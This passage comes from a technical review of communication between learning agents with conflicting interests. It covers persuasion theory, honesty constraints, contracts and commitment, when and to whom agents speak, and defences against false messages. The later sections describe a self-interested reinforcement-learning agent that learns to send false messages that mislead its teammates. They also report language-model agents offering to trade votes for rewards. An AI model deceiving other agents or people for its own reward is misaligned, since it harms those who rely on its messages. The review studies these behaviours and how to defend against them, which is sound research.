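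The senders with constraints were not purely self-interested, since the training program corrected them whenever their signals would have misled the receiver too much. Lin and colleagues measured honesty as the probability of sending signal 1 for a strong student minus the probability of sending it for a weak one. This difference is 1 for honest letters, 1/2 at the sender's optimum and 0 for babbling. Honesty rose as they strengthened the correction by increasing λ or ε, and levelled off, with the sender very honest, once λ passed about 3.75 or ε about 0.15. Whoever sets λ and ε therefore decides, in effect, how the professor and the recruiter share the gains.

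In a harder task, Reaching Goals, the receiver moves around a grid of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 squares for 50 steps. It earns a reward for reaching a green apple but sees only its own position. The sender sees the whole grid but cannot move, and it earns a reward when the receiver reaches a red apple. At every step, each agent also receives a penalty that grows with the receiver's distance from the apple that agent wants. The receiver can go to only one apple at a time, so one agent's gain usually delays the other's. The conflict is greater on a larger grid because the apples tend to be further apart.

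Each signal now affects where the receiver will be when the next one arrives. Lin and colleagues conclude that the signalling gradient was essential in this task, unlike in the letter task. On the smaller grid, they also varied what the receiver could see. A receiver that can find its own way has less reason to accept advice that serves the sender, and the sender earned most when the receiver saw nothing, less when it saw its own position, and least when it also saw the green apple.

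### Looking inside the receiver

The sender's training program must pass calculations through the receiver's network to compute the signalling gradient. The constraints also require the receiver's policy and an estimate of its future rewards. Agents with conflicting interests would not normally share these, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

They reply that researchers commonly train agents together in a simulation, where all the data are available, and then run them separately. The sender can learn from a stand-in receiver in the simulation, and should then be able to persuade any rational, self-interested receiver without further access. If the sender cannot see the receiver's policy or observations even during training, it could estimate them.

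This is a reasonable answer for a game like the letter, where any sensible recruiter wants the same thing, but it is weaker for the meaning of the signals. Signal 1 stood for a strong student in some training runs and a weak one in others. Each recruiter understood the professor it had trained with, but if paired with a professor from the other kind of run, it would hire the weak students and reject the strong ones.

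The constraints also assume that the receiver takes the best action for it now. A recruiter that thinks ahead might hire nobody for a while, even when the letters are worth following, to push the professor toward honesty. Lin and colleagues point out that persuading far-sighted receivers is computationally hard in general. They suggest the margin ε as a practical remedy, because a receiver that gains more from the letters has less reason to ignore them.

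### The least honesty a receiver will accept

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, describe the sender's honesty with one number, p, which the sender commits to at the start of an episode. At each step, with probability p, the sender recommends the action that is best for the receiver. Otherwise it recommends the action that is best for itself.

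Let V_RR be the receiver's return if it always follows advice meant to help it, and V_RS its return if it always follows advice that serves the sender. Let U⁰ be its return without any advice. Following the advice is worthwhile if

p V_RR + (1 − p) V_RS ≥ U⁰

so the sender needs a p of at least

p_min = (U⁰ − V_RS) / (V_RR − V_RS)

The sender's return falls as p rises, so it chooses p_min, or 0 if p_min is negative. In the letter example, V_RR is 1/3, V_RS is −1/3 because the professor would like the recruiter to hire everyone, and U⁰ is 0. This gives p_min = 1/2. Both kinds of advice favour hiring a strong student, so the professor recommends every strong student and half of the weak ones, as in the calculation above. A higher U⁰ raises p_min, so a receiver that can do well alone gets more honest advice.

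Sreenivas and Larson then let both sides learn the letter game over 200,000 letters. The professor chose from a list of schemes and kept each choice for 50 letters. It mostly settled on two schemes. In one, it recommended every strong student and 45% of the weak ones. In the other, it recommended no strong students and 55% of the weak ones. The second is the first with the labels swapped, so the letter without a recommendation is the one that favors the student. The recruiter could work this out because it saw the scheme as well as the letter.

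Over 100 trials, the professor earned 0.54 on average and the recruiter 0.06. If the professor had always used either scheme and the recruiter had always made its best reply, they would have earned 0.63 and 0.03. Experimentation during learning probably explains much of the gap. When the researchers gave the professor a longer list with finer steps, its average reward fell to 0.45 because it spent more time experimenting.

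### Selling advice for a share of the reward

In a second version, the sender proposes a contract that specifies p and the share c of the receiver's reward that the sender will take. If the receiver accepts, it gets advice and keeps 1 − c of its reward. If it refuses, it acts alone. The sender also bears a share c of the receiver's losses, so bad advice now reduces the sender's own reward.

Moving from fully selfish to fully honest advice costs the sender V_SS − V_SR, the difference between its own returns under the two. It also raises the receiver's return by V_RR − V_RS, of which the sender collects a share c. Honesty pays the sender if c is above

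ĉ = (V_SS − V_SR) / (V_RR − V_RS)

In the recommendation letter game, both differences are 2/3, so ĉ = 1 and no share smaller than the whole reward makes the professor honest. Contracts changed little in the experiment, where the professor earned 0.55 and the recruiter 0.02.

Contracts can help more when bad advice hurts the receiver more than it helps the sender. Suppose a weak hire gives the recruiter −3 instead of −1. V_RS is then 1/3 − 2 = −5/3, and ĉ falls to 1/3. Without a contract, the professor can recommend only one weak student in six, which gives it 0.44 and the recruiter 0. If the professor writes honest letters in return for half the recruiter's payoff, it gets 0.5 and the recruiter 0.17, so both gain. But because the professor makes the offer, it could ask for a larger share, which would bring it almost 0.67 and leave the recruiter almost nothing.

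The grid-world experiments show the same tension. The receiver collects objects on a 10 × 10 grid and values only apples. The sender sees the whole grid, and Sreenivas and Larson represent the sender's interests as an angle. At 0° it values only apples, at 45° apples and diamonds equally, at 90° only diamonds, and at 180° it loses reward for every apple collected. The receiver sees about 10% of the grid in one version and about 50% in the other. The table gives average rewards per episode, which include some deductions and can therefore be negative.

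| Grid the receiver sees | Angle | Free advice: receiver | Free advice: sender | Contract: receiver | Contract: sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0° | 53.7 | 53.7 | 6.3 | 78.5 |
| 10% | 45° | 33.2 | 49.5 | 5.5 | 69.3 |
| 10% | 90° | −6.3 | 47.7 | −3.4 | 34.8 |
| 50% | 0° | 53.7 | 53.7 | 20.1 | 81.0 |
| 50% | 45° | 46.6 | 32.2 | 20.8 | 56.7 |
| 50% | 90° | 35.3 | −3.4 | 20.2 | 6.5 |

Acting alone, the receiver earned −20.8 when it saw 10% of the grid and 11.7 when it saw 50%. Free advice therefore helped it in every row, even where the sender wanted only diamonds. When the receiver saw little, the sender typically chose p = 0 and recommended whatever served its own interests. When the receiver saw half the grid, the sender gave more honest advice, as long as their interests did not differ too much.

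Contracts made the sender more honest. When the receiver saw 10% of the grid and the angle between the agents' interests was 45°, the receiver collected more apples with a contract than without one (58.8 instead of 53.3) and about half as many diamonds. But the sender usually charged at least 80% of the receiver's reward when the receiver saw little and their interests were reasonably close, so the receiver ended up much worse off than with free advice. At 0° the sender was already honest, so the contract only transferred reward to the sender.

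Sreenivas and Larson found that the two agents' combined reward was lower with contracts than with free advice at all six angles and both levels of visibility they tested, though some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Payments cancel out in the total, so the loss came from the receiver collecting less. This is probably partly because a receiver that refused a contract got no advice. The sender also had to learn about 36 possible proposals, which may be why it earned less with contracts than without them at 90° and 10% visibility, even though it could have offered its advice for nothing.

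The receiver had more bargaining power when it could do better on its own. Sreenivas and Larson replaced its simple way of looking for apples with a systematic search, which raised the reward it earned alone from −20.8 to −11.1 when it saw 10% of the grid. At 0°, it then kept 24.9 under a contract instead of 6.3.

The sender's advantage in these games comes partly from making the only offer. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of a signalling scheme as a negotiation over the 2/3 that the professor and the recruiter can share. OpenAI's o3 language model played both sides, with instructions to be rational and self-interested. When the same side always proposed, it ended up with 0.66. When the sides took turns proposing, the side whose proposal succeeded got 0.49 on average, while an equal split would have given each side 0.33. These results suggest that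 a receiver allowed to make counteroffers would keep more. However, they come from 12 runs of each version with a capable language model, and trained agents may play differently.

### Making false claims expensive

A cost on sending a message can separate true claims from false ones if only senders with true claims find it worth paying. Suppose a gap in traffic is worth 10 to a ramp car that can't brake in time and 1 to a car that is merely impatient. If the warning costs 3, only the car that can't brake will send it, so the main-road car can believe it. A price on priority at a merge relies on this effect. The cost can also differ between senders. In the economist Michael Spence's classic model, able people find education easier than others do, so a degree can reveal ability even if it teaches nothing. Garrido-Merchán lists possible equivalents for learning agents, such as a limited bandwidth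 budget or a time step the agent could have spent on a physical action, which must be worth more to some agents than to others. A flat fee does not help in the letter game, because the professor gains 1 from any hire and so would pay the fee for all students or for none.

The professor needs a penalty that applies only to false recommendations. Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, studies payments that depend on what the receiver did and on the true state, which someone verifies afterwards. Before meeting the student, the professor might promise to pay a third party a fine of 2 if the recruiter hires a student who turns out to be weak. The professor would then lose more from the fine than it gains from the hire, so the recruiter can trust the letters. Each side gets 1/3, and the professor never has to pay the fine.

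The professor can do better by making the fine uncertain. Suppose it publicly commits to a coin toss that decides whether the fine applies, and only the professor sees the result. It then recommends only strong students if the fine applies, and everyone if it doesn't. The recruiter sees recommendations for all the strong students and half of the weak ones, which is the scheme that gives the professor 2/3. Geffner proves more generally that, with private lotteries over such fines, a sender who commits only to payments has the same best payoff as one who can commit to a signalling scheme.

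A refund from the professor can replace information altogether. If the professor pays the recruiter 1/2 for every weak hire, the recruiter breaks even by hiring everyone without reading the letters, and the professor again keeps 2/3. Payments from the recruiter are less useful here. To stop the professor from recommending weak students, the recruiter would have to offer the professor 1 for each weak student not hired. That would cost 2/3 on average, more than the 1/3 the recruiter gains from honest letters.

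Geffner also shows that if both sides can promise payments and they choose their promises simultaneously, some equilibria can have a lower total reward than every equilibrium of the game without payments. The results assume that the sender can afford whatever it promises and that someone enforces the payments.

### Where commitment comes from when nobody enforces it

In *Information Bargaining*, Lin and colleagues divide a commitment into three parts: the sender chooses a scheme before the game starts, tells the receiver truthfully what it is, and then follows it. Following it is the difficult part, because after meeting a weak student, the professor always gains by recommending that student, whatever it promised.

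Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples where an institution supplies the commitment. US law requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the defendant, schools publish grading policies, and medical journals require researchers to register trials before they enrol patients. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the outcomes stay the same if the sender can withhold results, provided that the receiver knows which investigation the sender ran and can verify what it does report. Where the sender cannot commit, their solution still gives an upper limit on what it can gain from any form of communication.

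For automated senders, Dughmi suggests publishing the source code of the signalling scheme and letting receivers check it over time with statistical tests or audits. *Signaling With Commitment* (2023) lists algorithms, AI and smart contracts among possible sources of commitment. A trained agent has one advantage over a professor, because its scheme stops changing once its weights do. An auditor could also run a copy of it on thousands of invented students. This assures receivers only as long as the owner does not secretly replace the network.

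Without such access, a receiver would have trouble checking a scheme that is partly random. One letter recommending a weak student is enough to disprove a promise of complete honesty, but not a promise to recommend half of the weak students. If the professor recommended 60% of them instead, the share of strong students among those hired would fall from 50% to about 45%. The recruiter would need to hire roughly 500 students to distinguish this from bad luck with reasonable confidence.

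Repeated dealings can replace part of the missing commitment. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020) analyses a sender that meets many receivers over time and has a cost of lying that only it knows. The sender's best equilibrium payoff lies between what it could get if receivers knew its lying cost and what it would get with full commitment. However large the cost, there is no equilibrium in which the sender always follows the scheme it would have chosen under full commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) proves that if the receiver has a suitable way to punish the sender, some equilibrium gives the sender the same payoff as full commitment. The theorem does not show that learning agents would find that equilibrium.

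Some researchers expect training to provide the commitment. According to *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), agents that interact for a long time come to know each other's strategies, which resembles a sender announcing its scheme. Lin, Li and colleagues make a similar argument for their signalling game, but their own results count against it, at least in the letter example. The professors that learned from their own reward without obedience constraints ended up babbling, even though they interacted with their recruiters many times. Calvano and colleagues' results also count against the argument, since their sender kept changing what its messages meant even though the receiver always knew the current code.

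Sreenivas and Larson treat enforcement as a modelling assumption. In their experiments, the program enforces the sender's scheme and transfers the payments. Lin and colleagues warn that without a reputation system or some other way for past receivers to inform later ones, a sender can announce a respectable scheme and use an exploitative one. Two cars that meet once at a merge have no shared history and no time for an audit. Any commitment behind the ramp car's warning would have to exist before the cars met, for example because a regulator had tested the software and could penalise the manufacturer for false warnings.

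## Choosing when to speak and to whom

A car on a ramp can choose whether to send warnings and, on some channels, who receives them, even when no regulator or payment backs those warnings. Agents can learn to make both choices from their rewards, although the best-known experiments involve less conflict between agents than their labels suggest.

### A gate trained on the sender's own reward

*Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) introduced IC3Net, the system in which opponents learned to stop communicating. It builds on CommNet, an earlier design where every agent sends its memory to all the others at every step.

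1. An agent updates its memory, a list of 128 numbers, from what it sees and from the messages that reached it.
2. A small network, the gate, reads this memory and puts out two probabilities, one for speaking and one for staying silent. A random draw with these probabilities settles the choice for the next step.
3. If the agent speaks, its memory goes out to all the others. If it stays silent, zeros go out instead.
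4. Each agent averages what came in, zeros included, passes the average through a learned transformation and adds it to its next observation.

An agent therefore shows its memory to everyone or to no one.

IC3Net trains an agent's decision to send a message differently from the message's contents. A gate makes the decision by a yes-or-no draw, which gradients cannot pass through, so it learns by REINFORCE, a trial-and-error method that makes a choice more frequent when a high return for the agent followed it. The message is the agent's memory, which consists of real numbers, so gradients from the receivers' rewards flow back through it, as in DIAL, and shape what it contains. An agent can therefore learn to withhold what would hurt it, but its training gives it little reason to lie, because the contents are trained to raise the receivers' rewards.

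CommNet needed a shared reward because its agents formed a single network with a single training objective. Singh and colleagues instead treat the system as several copies of that network with the same weights. Each copy produces one agent's action and learns from that agent's reward, so the agents' interests can differ. Separate rewards also help teams, because under an average reward an agent that found the target and one that wandered about are rewarded equally, and neither learns what it contributed.

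### What a call does to the caller's reward

Singh and colleagues studied the gate in a game where hunters with a very short range of vision search a grid for a stationary prey. A hunter loses 0.05 per step while it searches. Once it reaches the prey, it stays there and earns a positive reward at every step. The size of this reward depends on the version of the game and on n, the number of hunters on the prey.

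| Version | Reward per step on the prey | Alone | After a second hunter arrives | How often hunters spoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.05 × n | 0.05 | 0.10 | Almost always |
| Mixed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Some of the time |
| Competitive | 0.05 / n | 0.05 | 0.025 | Rarely, and only before reaching the prey |

A hunter that calls a second one to the prey doubles its own reward in the cooperative version, leaves it unchanged in the mixed one and halves it in the competitive one. The formula printed in the paper is inconsistent with this for the mixed version. It multiplies the reward by |λ|, where λ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three versions, so a hunter in the mixed game would earn nothing on the prey. The factor is probably a misprint, since the paper's text gives a reward of 0.05, as does *TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2018), which reuses the game.

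Even the competitive version is not zero-sum. The newcomer goes from losing 0.05 per step to earning 0.025, a gain of 0.075, while the caller loses only 0.025. Both would be better off if the newcomer gave the caller between 0.025 and 0.075 per step, but the hunters cannot transfer reward to each other.

Even the mixed version, as described, gives hunters that have reached the prey a small reason to let the last one search for longer. They earn rewards while on the prey, and the episode ends once every hunter has reached it. Singh and colleagues nevertheless write that communicating brings neither loss nor benefit in this version.

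In these gate experiments, the prey could speak too. It earned 0.05 per step until a hunter found it, then nothing. It learned to stay silent in all three versions, but this took longest in the cooperative version because the prey shared its network weights with hunters that were learning to talk.

### How much conflict the game contained

Noukhovitch and colleagues dispute that this is evidence about communication between competitors. They argue that the mixed version contains no competition and is implicitly cooperative. They say the competitive version combines a fully cooperative search with a fully competitive stage, and its result is essentially that nobody communicates. They also object that opponents shared parameters. When all hunters use the same weights, a hunter that learns to speak while searching also makes its rivals speak more, and it benefits from their messages. A car does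 not get this benefit from cars trained by another company.

This criticism does not affect the finding about separate rewards, because that finding does not depend on conflict. On a 20 × 20 grid with ten hunters in the mixed version, IC3Net needed 52.4 steps on average to finish. CommNet, with its average reward, needed 76.5, and agents with separate rewards and no channel needed 75.0. The gate does not explain the gain, since hunters with separate rewards and a gate fixed open took 50.2 steps. The size of the gain is in doubt. Kaman (2026), in *When to Communicate*, trained IC3Net five times on the same task and got about 75 steps, no better than the agents without a channel in the original experiment. Kaman suspects that the original researchers tuned settings they did not report.

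The prey's silence is also still good evidence, because its interests opposed the hunters' and it learned to be quiet even though the shared weights pushed it toward speaking. The same is true of the hunters that went quiet once they stood on the prey in the competitive version. Both results show agents withholding information from rivals, as theory predicts, but neither shows rivals telling each other anything useful. The negotiation game gives better evidence of learned withholding, because the first mover hid its proposals and the two agents trained independently.

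In the mixed version, a hunter's own reward hardly depends on whether it speaks, so REINFORCE learns when to speak almost entirely from random variation in reward. This may explain why Kaman saw IC3Net's rate of speaking fluctuate throughout training. Kaman attributes the fluctuation to the noisiness of REINFORCE itself, and both explanations could be right.

### Addressing a message

IC3Net's gate sends an agent's message to all the other agents or to none. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) defines targeted communication as letting agents choose which others to communicate with. TarMAC, built by Das and colleagues, does this with attention, which weights inputs by how well they match what the receiving agent is looking for.

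1. Each sender i broadcasts a message in two parts, a signature kᵢ of 16 numbers that describes whom the message is for, and a value vᵢ of 32 numbers that carries the content.
2. Each receiver j computes a query qⱼ, also 16 numbers, from its own memory.
3. The receiver multiplies its query with each signature, number by number, and adds up the products. A high total means a good match.
4. It divides the totals by √16 and turns them into weights that add up to 1, each proportional to e raised to the scaled total.
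5. Its input for the next step is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

In the system of Das and colleagues, senders address messages to agents with certain properties rather than to named agents. For example, any car travelling from west to east can pick up a message meant for such cars. In one of their tasks, four agents each looked for a patch of a given colour in an image. When one agent passed over blue, the agent that needed blue began to attend to it and later reached the spot. With four agents looking for three different colours, the success rate rose from 69.1% without messages to 82.4% when agents averaged all messages and 85.8% when they used attention. When all four looked for red, attention did no better than averaging (89.5% for both), as one would expect if every message matters equally to everyone.

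Graph methods treat agents as points and decide which pairs to link. *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes G2ANet, which uses hard attention to determine whether two agents communicate and then soft attention to weight the messages that get through. ATOC, a design by Jiang and Lu, lets an agent start a group that exchanges messages for a number of steps. According to *A Modular Perspective*, ATOC's agents learn when to start a group but cannot choose its members, because the group consists of whichever agents are nearby.

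### When a recipient may be a rival

Soft attention never gives a message a weight of exactly zero. If a receiver's scaled scores are 3 for a teammate's message and 0 for a rival's, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, so the rival's message still affects the input. Das and colleagues call this leakage and consider soft attention poorly suited to competition because of it. They add that an agent should first decide whether to communicate at all, and only then choose who receives its message.

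A second difficulty is that in TarMAC the sender broadcasts the whole message and each receiver computes its own weights. The sender's signature can indicate who the message is for, but it can't stop other agents from reading it. A rival that learns from its own reward can form whatever query brings in the messages it finds useful, including those meant for another agent. G2ANet's hard links remove this leakage, but they depend on how relevant a message is to the receiver's decision, and a sender may want to withhold a message from a rival because it is highly relevant.

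Das and colleagues combined their attention mechanism with IC3Net's gate. In the mixed hunting game with ten hunters, the combination finished in an average of 41.7 steps, or 35.6 when agents exchanged two rounds of messages before each move, compared with the published 52.4 for IC3Net alone. These averages come from three runs, and Kaman could not reproduce the IC3Net baseline. The game also contains almost no rivalry, so the result shows that better addressing helps agents who risk little by communicating. The combined agent still has only one gate, so opening it for an ally also sends some of the message to every rival on the channel.

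### Recent work is scarce

Few recent studies train agents to choose their listeners when the agents' rewards truly conflict. Much of the field still assumes that agents cooperate as a team. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (2026), for instance, formulates its learning problem as cooperative.

Kaman's own method comes closer, because each agent has its own reward and decides separately whether to message each other agent. Every agent turns its memory into a belief, a set of eight probabilities over learned categories. Agent i sends to agent j only if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their beliefs at the previous step exceeds a threshold. With the best of four thresholds, hunters on the large grid finished in 73.8 steps and succeeded 42% of the time, against 75.3 steps and 31% for IC3Net. The difference in steps is about as large as the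 spread between runs, and IC3Net did slightly better on the smaller grid.

The rule of sending a message when the listener has most to learn suits agents that lose nothing by sharing information. An agent that followed it with a rival would send messages whether or not it gained from them. It would also need to know what the rival believes, which the rival has no reason to reveal.

*Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a simple task in which one agent sees where a reward is buried on a 4 × 4 grid and another has to dig for it. The first agent earns nothing whatever happens, so its reward gives it no incentive to say where to dig. The paper's method, as its title indicates, produces messages without using the reward.

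Language models sometimes communicate without such an incentive. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, gave five copies of a model eight hidden mathematical functions each. Each copy could test each function on a few inputs and was scored only on its own predictions. A message board was available, but the instructions mentioned neither the other agents nor any duty to share. When all five had the same functions and eight tests for each, GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run and Google's Argon 4 about 29, while Claude Opus 5.5 posted none. The board raised Argon's average score from 0.63 to 0.94 out of 1. The models that used the board posted more when their tasks overlapped more, and least when they had the most tests of their own.

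No agent in that experiment lost anything when another did well, so the experiment resembles the mixed hunting game. The copies also share their weights, so they share any habit of posting, and each copy benefits from what the others post.

Language models have faced real conflicts of interest in other games. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Claude sent 43 private messages per 100 agent-rounds, almost half of them offers to trade votes for rewards, while GPT-4o sent 18 and hardly ever offered a deal. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) introduces a conquest game in which agents must work out whom to approach, when and in what order. Both games test existing models, so they do not show how agents would learn to use a private channel from their own rewards.

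### Being overheard

In the experiment by Vanneste and colleagues, predators did worse when the prey could hear their messages. The predators' average rewards over training varied too much to show whether overheard messages were still better than no messages. The best rewards in each run varied far less, with standard deviations between 0.5 and 2. By that measure, overheard messages gave about three quarters of the benefit of private ones (19.6 of 26.0 points). However, the best reward in a run may have come before the prey had learned to use what they heard.

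The predators had no gate, so they could not choose to stay silent. Their message network was a single layer that turned the teammate's target into a number, and it learned from the teammate's errors. The training did not directly penalise messages for revealing information to the prey.

The Covert Communication task penalises messages that an adversary can decode. A speaker sends a message to a listener while the adversary also hears it, and only the two allies hold a key, which changes every episode. In *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020), the allies' reward is the difference between how well the listener and the adversary decode the message, so a code that both can read earns nothing. Allies whose training let them adapt quickly to changes in the others' behaviour exploited regularities in the adversary's guesses instead of using the key to encrypt the message,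 which is the obvious solution. Their approach works only until the adversary adjusts. *Cooperative and Competitive Biases for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the allies' rewards under two training methods fell as the adversary improved, while those under its own method stayed high.

Overhearing did no such harm in an experiment in *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). Each of two teams had one agent that saw an object and another that asked questions in a learned code, then named two of the object's attributes, such as colour and shape. The teams had different objects and tasks. During half of the training epochs, each team could hear the other's dialogue. In the tests, zeros replaced the overheard symbols, so overhearing could help a team only through what it had learned in training. The table gives accuracy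 on new objects, averaged over ten runs.

| Training | Better team | Other team |
|---|---|---|
| One team alone | 45.6% | – |
| Two teams without contact | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| Two teams that overhear each other | 65.7% | 23.1% |
| Overhearing and linked rewards | 78.3% | 28.3% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that competition improves the code. The first row is a poor comparison for the others, because picking the better of two teams raises the score by itself. Averaged over both teams, overhearing alone gave 44.4%, slightly less than a single team achieved. But training with overhearing stopped as soon as one team got every training example right, so the other team's figure is probably too low.

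The two experiments differ in what a listener could do to the speaker. Prey that learned which agent was pursuing them could run from it. In Liang's game with overhearing alone, neither team's reward depended on the other's answers. With linked rewards, a team that answered wrongly lost ten times as much if the other was right, but a correct team earned the same whether the other was right or wrong. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore regard the teams as cooperating in practice, each helping the other start developing its code.

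An audience can help the sender. *Going Public* (2026) analyses a principal who reports on a test to agents who then vote. It proves that, for any given test, public messages can bring about every outcome that private ones can, and sometimes more. Private messages do not change how anyone votes, because the principal could tell each voter whatever suited it, but public messages may be credible. The result applies to listeners whom the sender wants to convince, and a sender at a merge is usually not trying to convince an eavesdropper.

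### A rule for sending

These cases fit one rule. An agent should send a message m if

E[G | m] − E[G | silence] > c

where G is the sender's own return, c is the cost of sending, and each expectation takes in the reactions of everyone who hears. If the listeners' effects on the sender simply add up, the left side equals

Σⱼ Σₐ [pⱼ(a | m) − pⱼ(a | silence)] · uⱼ(a)

where pⱼ(a | m) is the probability that listener j takes action a after the message, and uⱼ(a) is what that action is worth to the sender. The influence reward of Jaques and colleagues measures the same kind of change in behaviour but leaves out u, so it pays for reactions that hurt the sender as much as for those that help.

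When a hunter's call would bring a second hunter to the prey with ten steps left, the left side of the rule is +0.5 in the cooperative game, 0 in the mixed game and −0.25 in the competitive game. The hunter should call in the cooperative game if the penalty for calling is below 0.5, stay silent in the mixed game if there is any penalty, and never call in the competitive game. Similarly, a driver leaving a parking space has a reason not to announce it if doing so carries any penalty. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) uses the team's version of the rule. It rewards a message for how far it moves teammates towards the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each statement.

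An agent that will meet the same partners again should also consider how speaking now will affect its later rewards, and listeners who expect a message may draw conclusions from silence. There may also be a limit to how much messages can add. Garrido-Merchán computes this limit for a game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way and both do worst if neither does. Without a channel, the equilibrium in which both players choose at random gives a combined payoff of 9.33. The best equilibrium with a shared random signal gives 10.5, and full cooperation would give 12. No learned code can close the gap from 10.5 to 12 unless the rewards change.

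Suppose a ramp car could ask the car on the main road to open a gap, which would save the ramp car 10 seconds. Without a message, the ramp car gets a gap 30% of the time. With a message, the main-road car opens one 80% of the time. Sending the message carries a penalty equivalent to half a second of delay. A third car, also on the ramp, may overhear the message and take the gap first.

| Message | Ramp car gets the gap | Net gain over silence |
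|---|---|---|
| Private | 80% | 4.5 seconds |
| Overheard, third car takes half of the gaps | 40% | 0.5 seconds |
| Overheard, third car takes three quarters | 20% | −1.5 seconds |

The ramp car should speak in the open only if the third car takes fewer than about 56% of the gaps. If the third car takes half of them, a private channel is worth up to 4 extra seconds to the ramp car. If it takes three quarters, the ramp car would stay silent without a private channel, which is worth 4.5 seconds. A private channel would instead hurt the ramp car if the third car were following close behind and only wanted to avoid a collision, because the third car would brake earlier if it heard the message.

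## False messages and how receivers guard against them

A sender that learns when to speak can also learn to send false messages. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) showed this in a team of honest agents after one of them began to learn from its own reward alone.

### One member of the team changes sides

In the first stage, all agents were prosocial. Each turned its local view into a list of numbers, sent the list to the agents within range and passed on what it received. The researchers then made one agent self-interested and continued its training while the others' networks stayed fixed. Because the channel was differentiable, this agent could learn how its messages changed the others' actions, but it was trained to maximize only its own reward.

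There were three tasks. In coverage, six agents explore a grid of 24 × 24 squares with random obstacles, and an agent earns 1 for entering a square that nobody has visited. Each agent remembers only its own visits, so it needs messages to avoid squares that others have covered. Split coverage is similar, but only the right half of the grid counts, and the agents reach it through a single gap. In path planning, 16 agents move around a small warehouse, and each earns 1 for every step it spends at its own goal. They cannot share a square or see each other. The table gives the average return per agent over 100 test episodes.

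| Task | Agent | All cooperative | One self-interested, silent | One self-interested, sending | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Others | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Coverage | Self-interested | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | Others | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Split coverage | Self-interested | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | Others | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
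| Path planning | Self-interested | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

Sending messages raised the self-interested agent's return by 128%, 229% and 112% in the three tasks. In split coverage it gained 63.3 and the other five together lost 63.5, so the messages only moved reward from the others to the self-interested agent. In path planning it gained 19.9 while the other 15 together lost about 290, probably because agents that plan around a false goal get in each other's way.

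To see what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct a sender's view from the honest agents' messages. When they applied it to the self-interested agent's messages, it returned squares that agent had not visited, or a goal that was not its own. The other agents still interpreted messages as they had before, so they made the same errors and were wrong about which area had been covered.

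The agent did not learn to mislead when it had nothing to gain. In one test, it explored one half of the grid while the others explored the other half, and they could still communicate. Its messages made no difference to anyone's return. Blumenkamp and Prorok conclude that false messages emerge when agents draw their rewards from a finite pool or compete for a resource. They add that the agent is not designed to be adversarial, since its training disregards the others' rewards.

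The last column shows the results after the rest of the team resumed training alongside the self-interested agent. The others recovered most of their loss, and the self-interested agent ended up with less than it had earned without communication. However, the team was adapting to a sender that had stopped learning, and Blumenkamp and Prorok leave training both sides at once to future work. The sender in Calvano's simulations kept changing its code when the receiver caught up, so a sender that was still learning might have found new ways to mislead.

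### Too trusting or too suspicious

A receiver trained only with honest teammates has never received more reward for doubting a message. Training reinforces acting on messages wherever they help, and each message always has the same meaning. When a false message arrives, the receiver acts as if it were true.

Training among self-interested senders can produce the opposite problem, in which receivers ignore true messages. In the earlier example of the weak brakes, suppose some ramp cars are honest and the rest always send the warning. If the main-road car cannot tell them apart and more than about half of the ramp cars are dishonest, it does best to ignore every warning, including the true ones.

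When 60% of cars are dishonest, the main-road car therefore loses 0.50 per merge on average, as much as it would without a radio. If it knew which cars were honest, it could believe those, ignore the others, and lose only 0.30. A good defence has to distinguish true messages from false ones, or honest senders from dishonest ones.

Most research on defences against false messages concerns teams with a shared reward and an outside attacker who alters some messages or takes over some agents. *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that filter messages, weight them by reliability, vote over them or train against varied attackers. Self-interested senders are a somewhat different problem because they do not seek harm for its own sake and tell the truth when it benefits them, so a receiver that rejects everything they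 send loses useful information.

### Checking a message against other evidence

Sometimes a receiver can refute a message from its own experience. If a message places the target somewhere the receiver has already searched and found nothing, the message is false. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* to argue that receivers should judge messages before acting on them.

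Herald, a module added to an already trained team, automates such a check (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026, *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*).

1. The receiver keeps a running summary of past messages. From this and its own current state, it predicts what a given teammate will send.
2. It measures how far the actual message is from the prediction, and how uncertain the prediction was. A surprising message is less suspicious if the receiver had little basis for a prediction.
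3. A classifier turns these measurements into a trust score between 0 and 1.
4. The receiver adjusts the score using the other teammates' messages. Those with higher trust scores count for more, and no single teammate can contribute more than a fixed amount.
5. If the final score is at least 0.5, the receiver accepts the message. Otherwise it discards the message and uses its own prediction instead.

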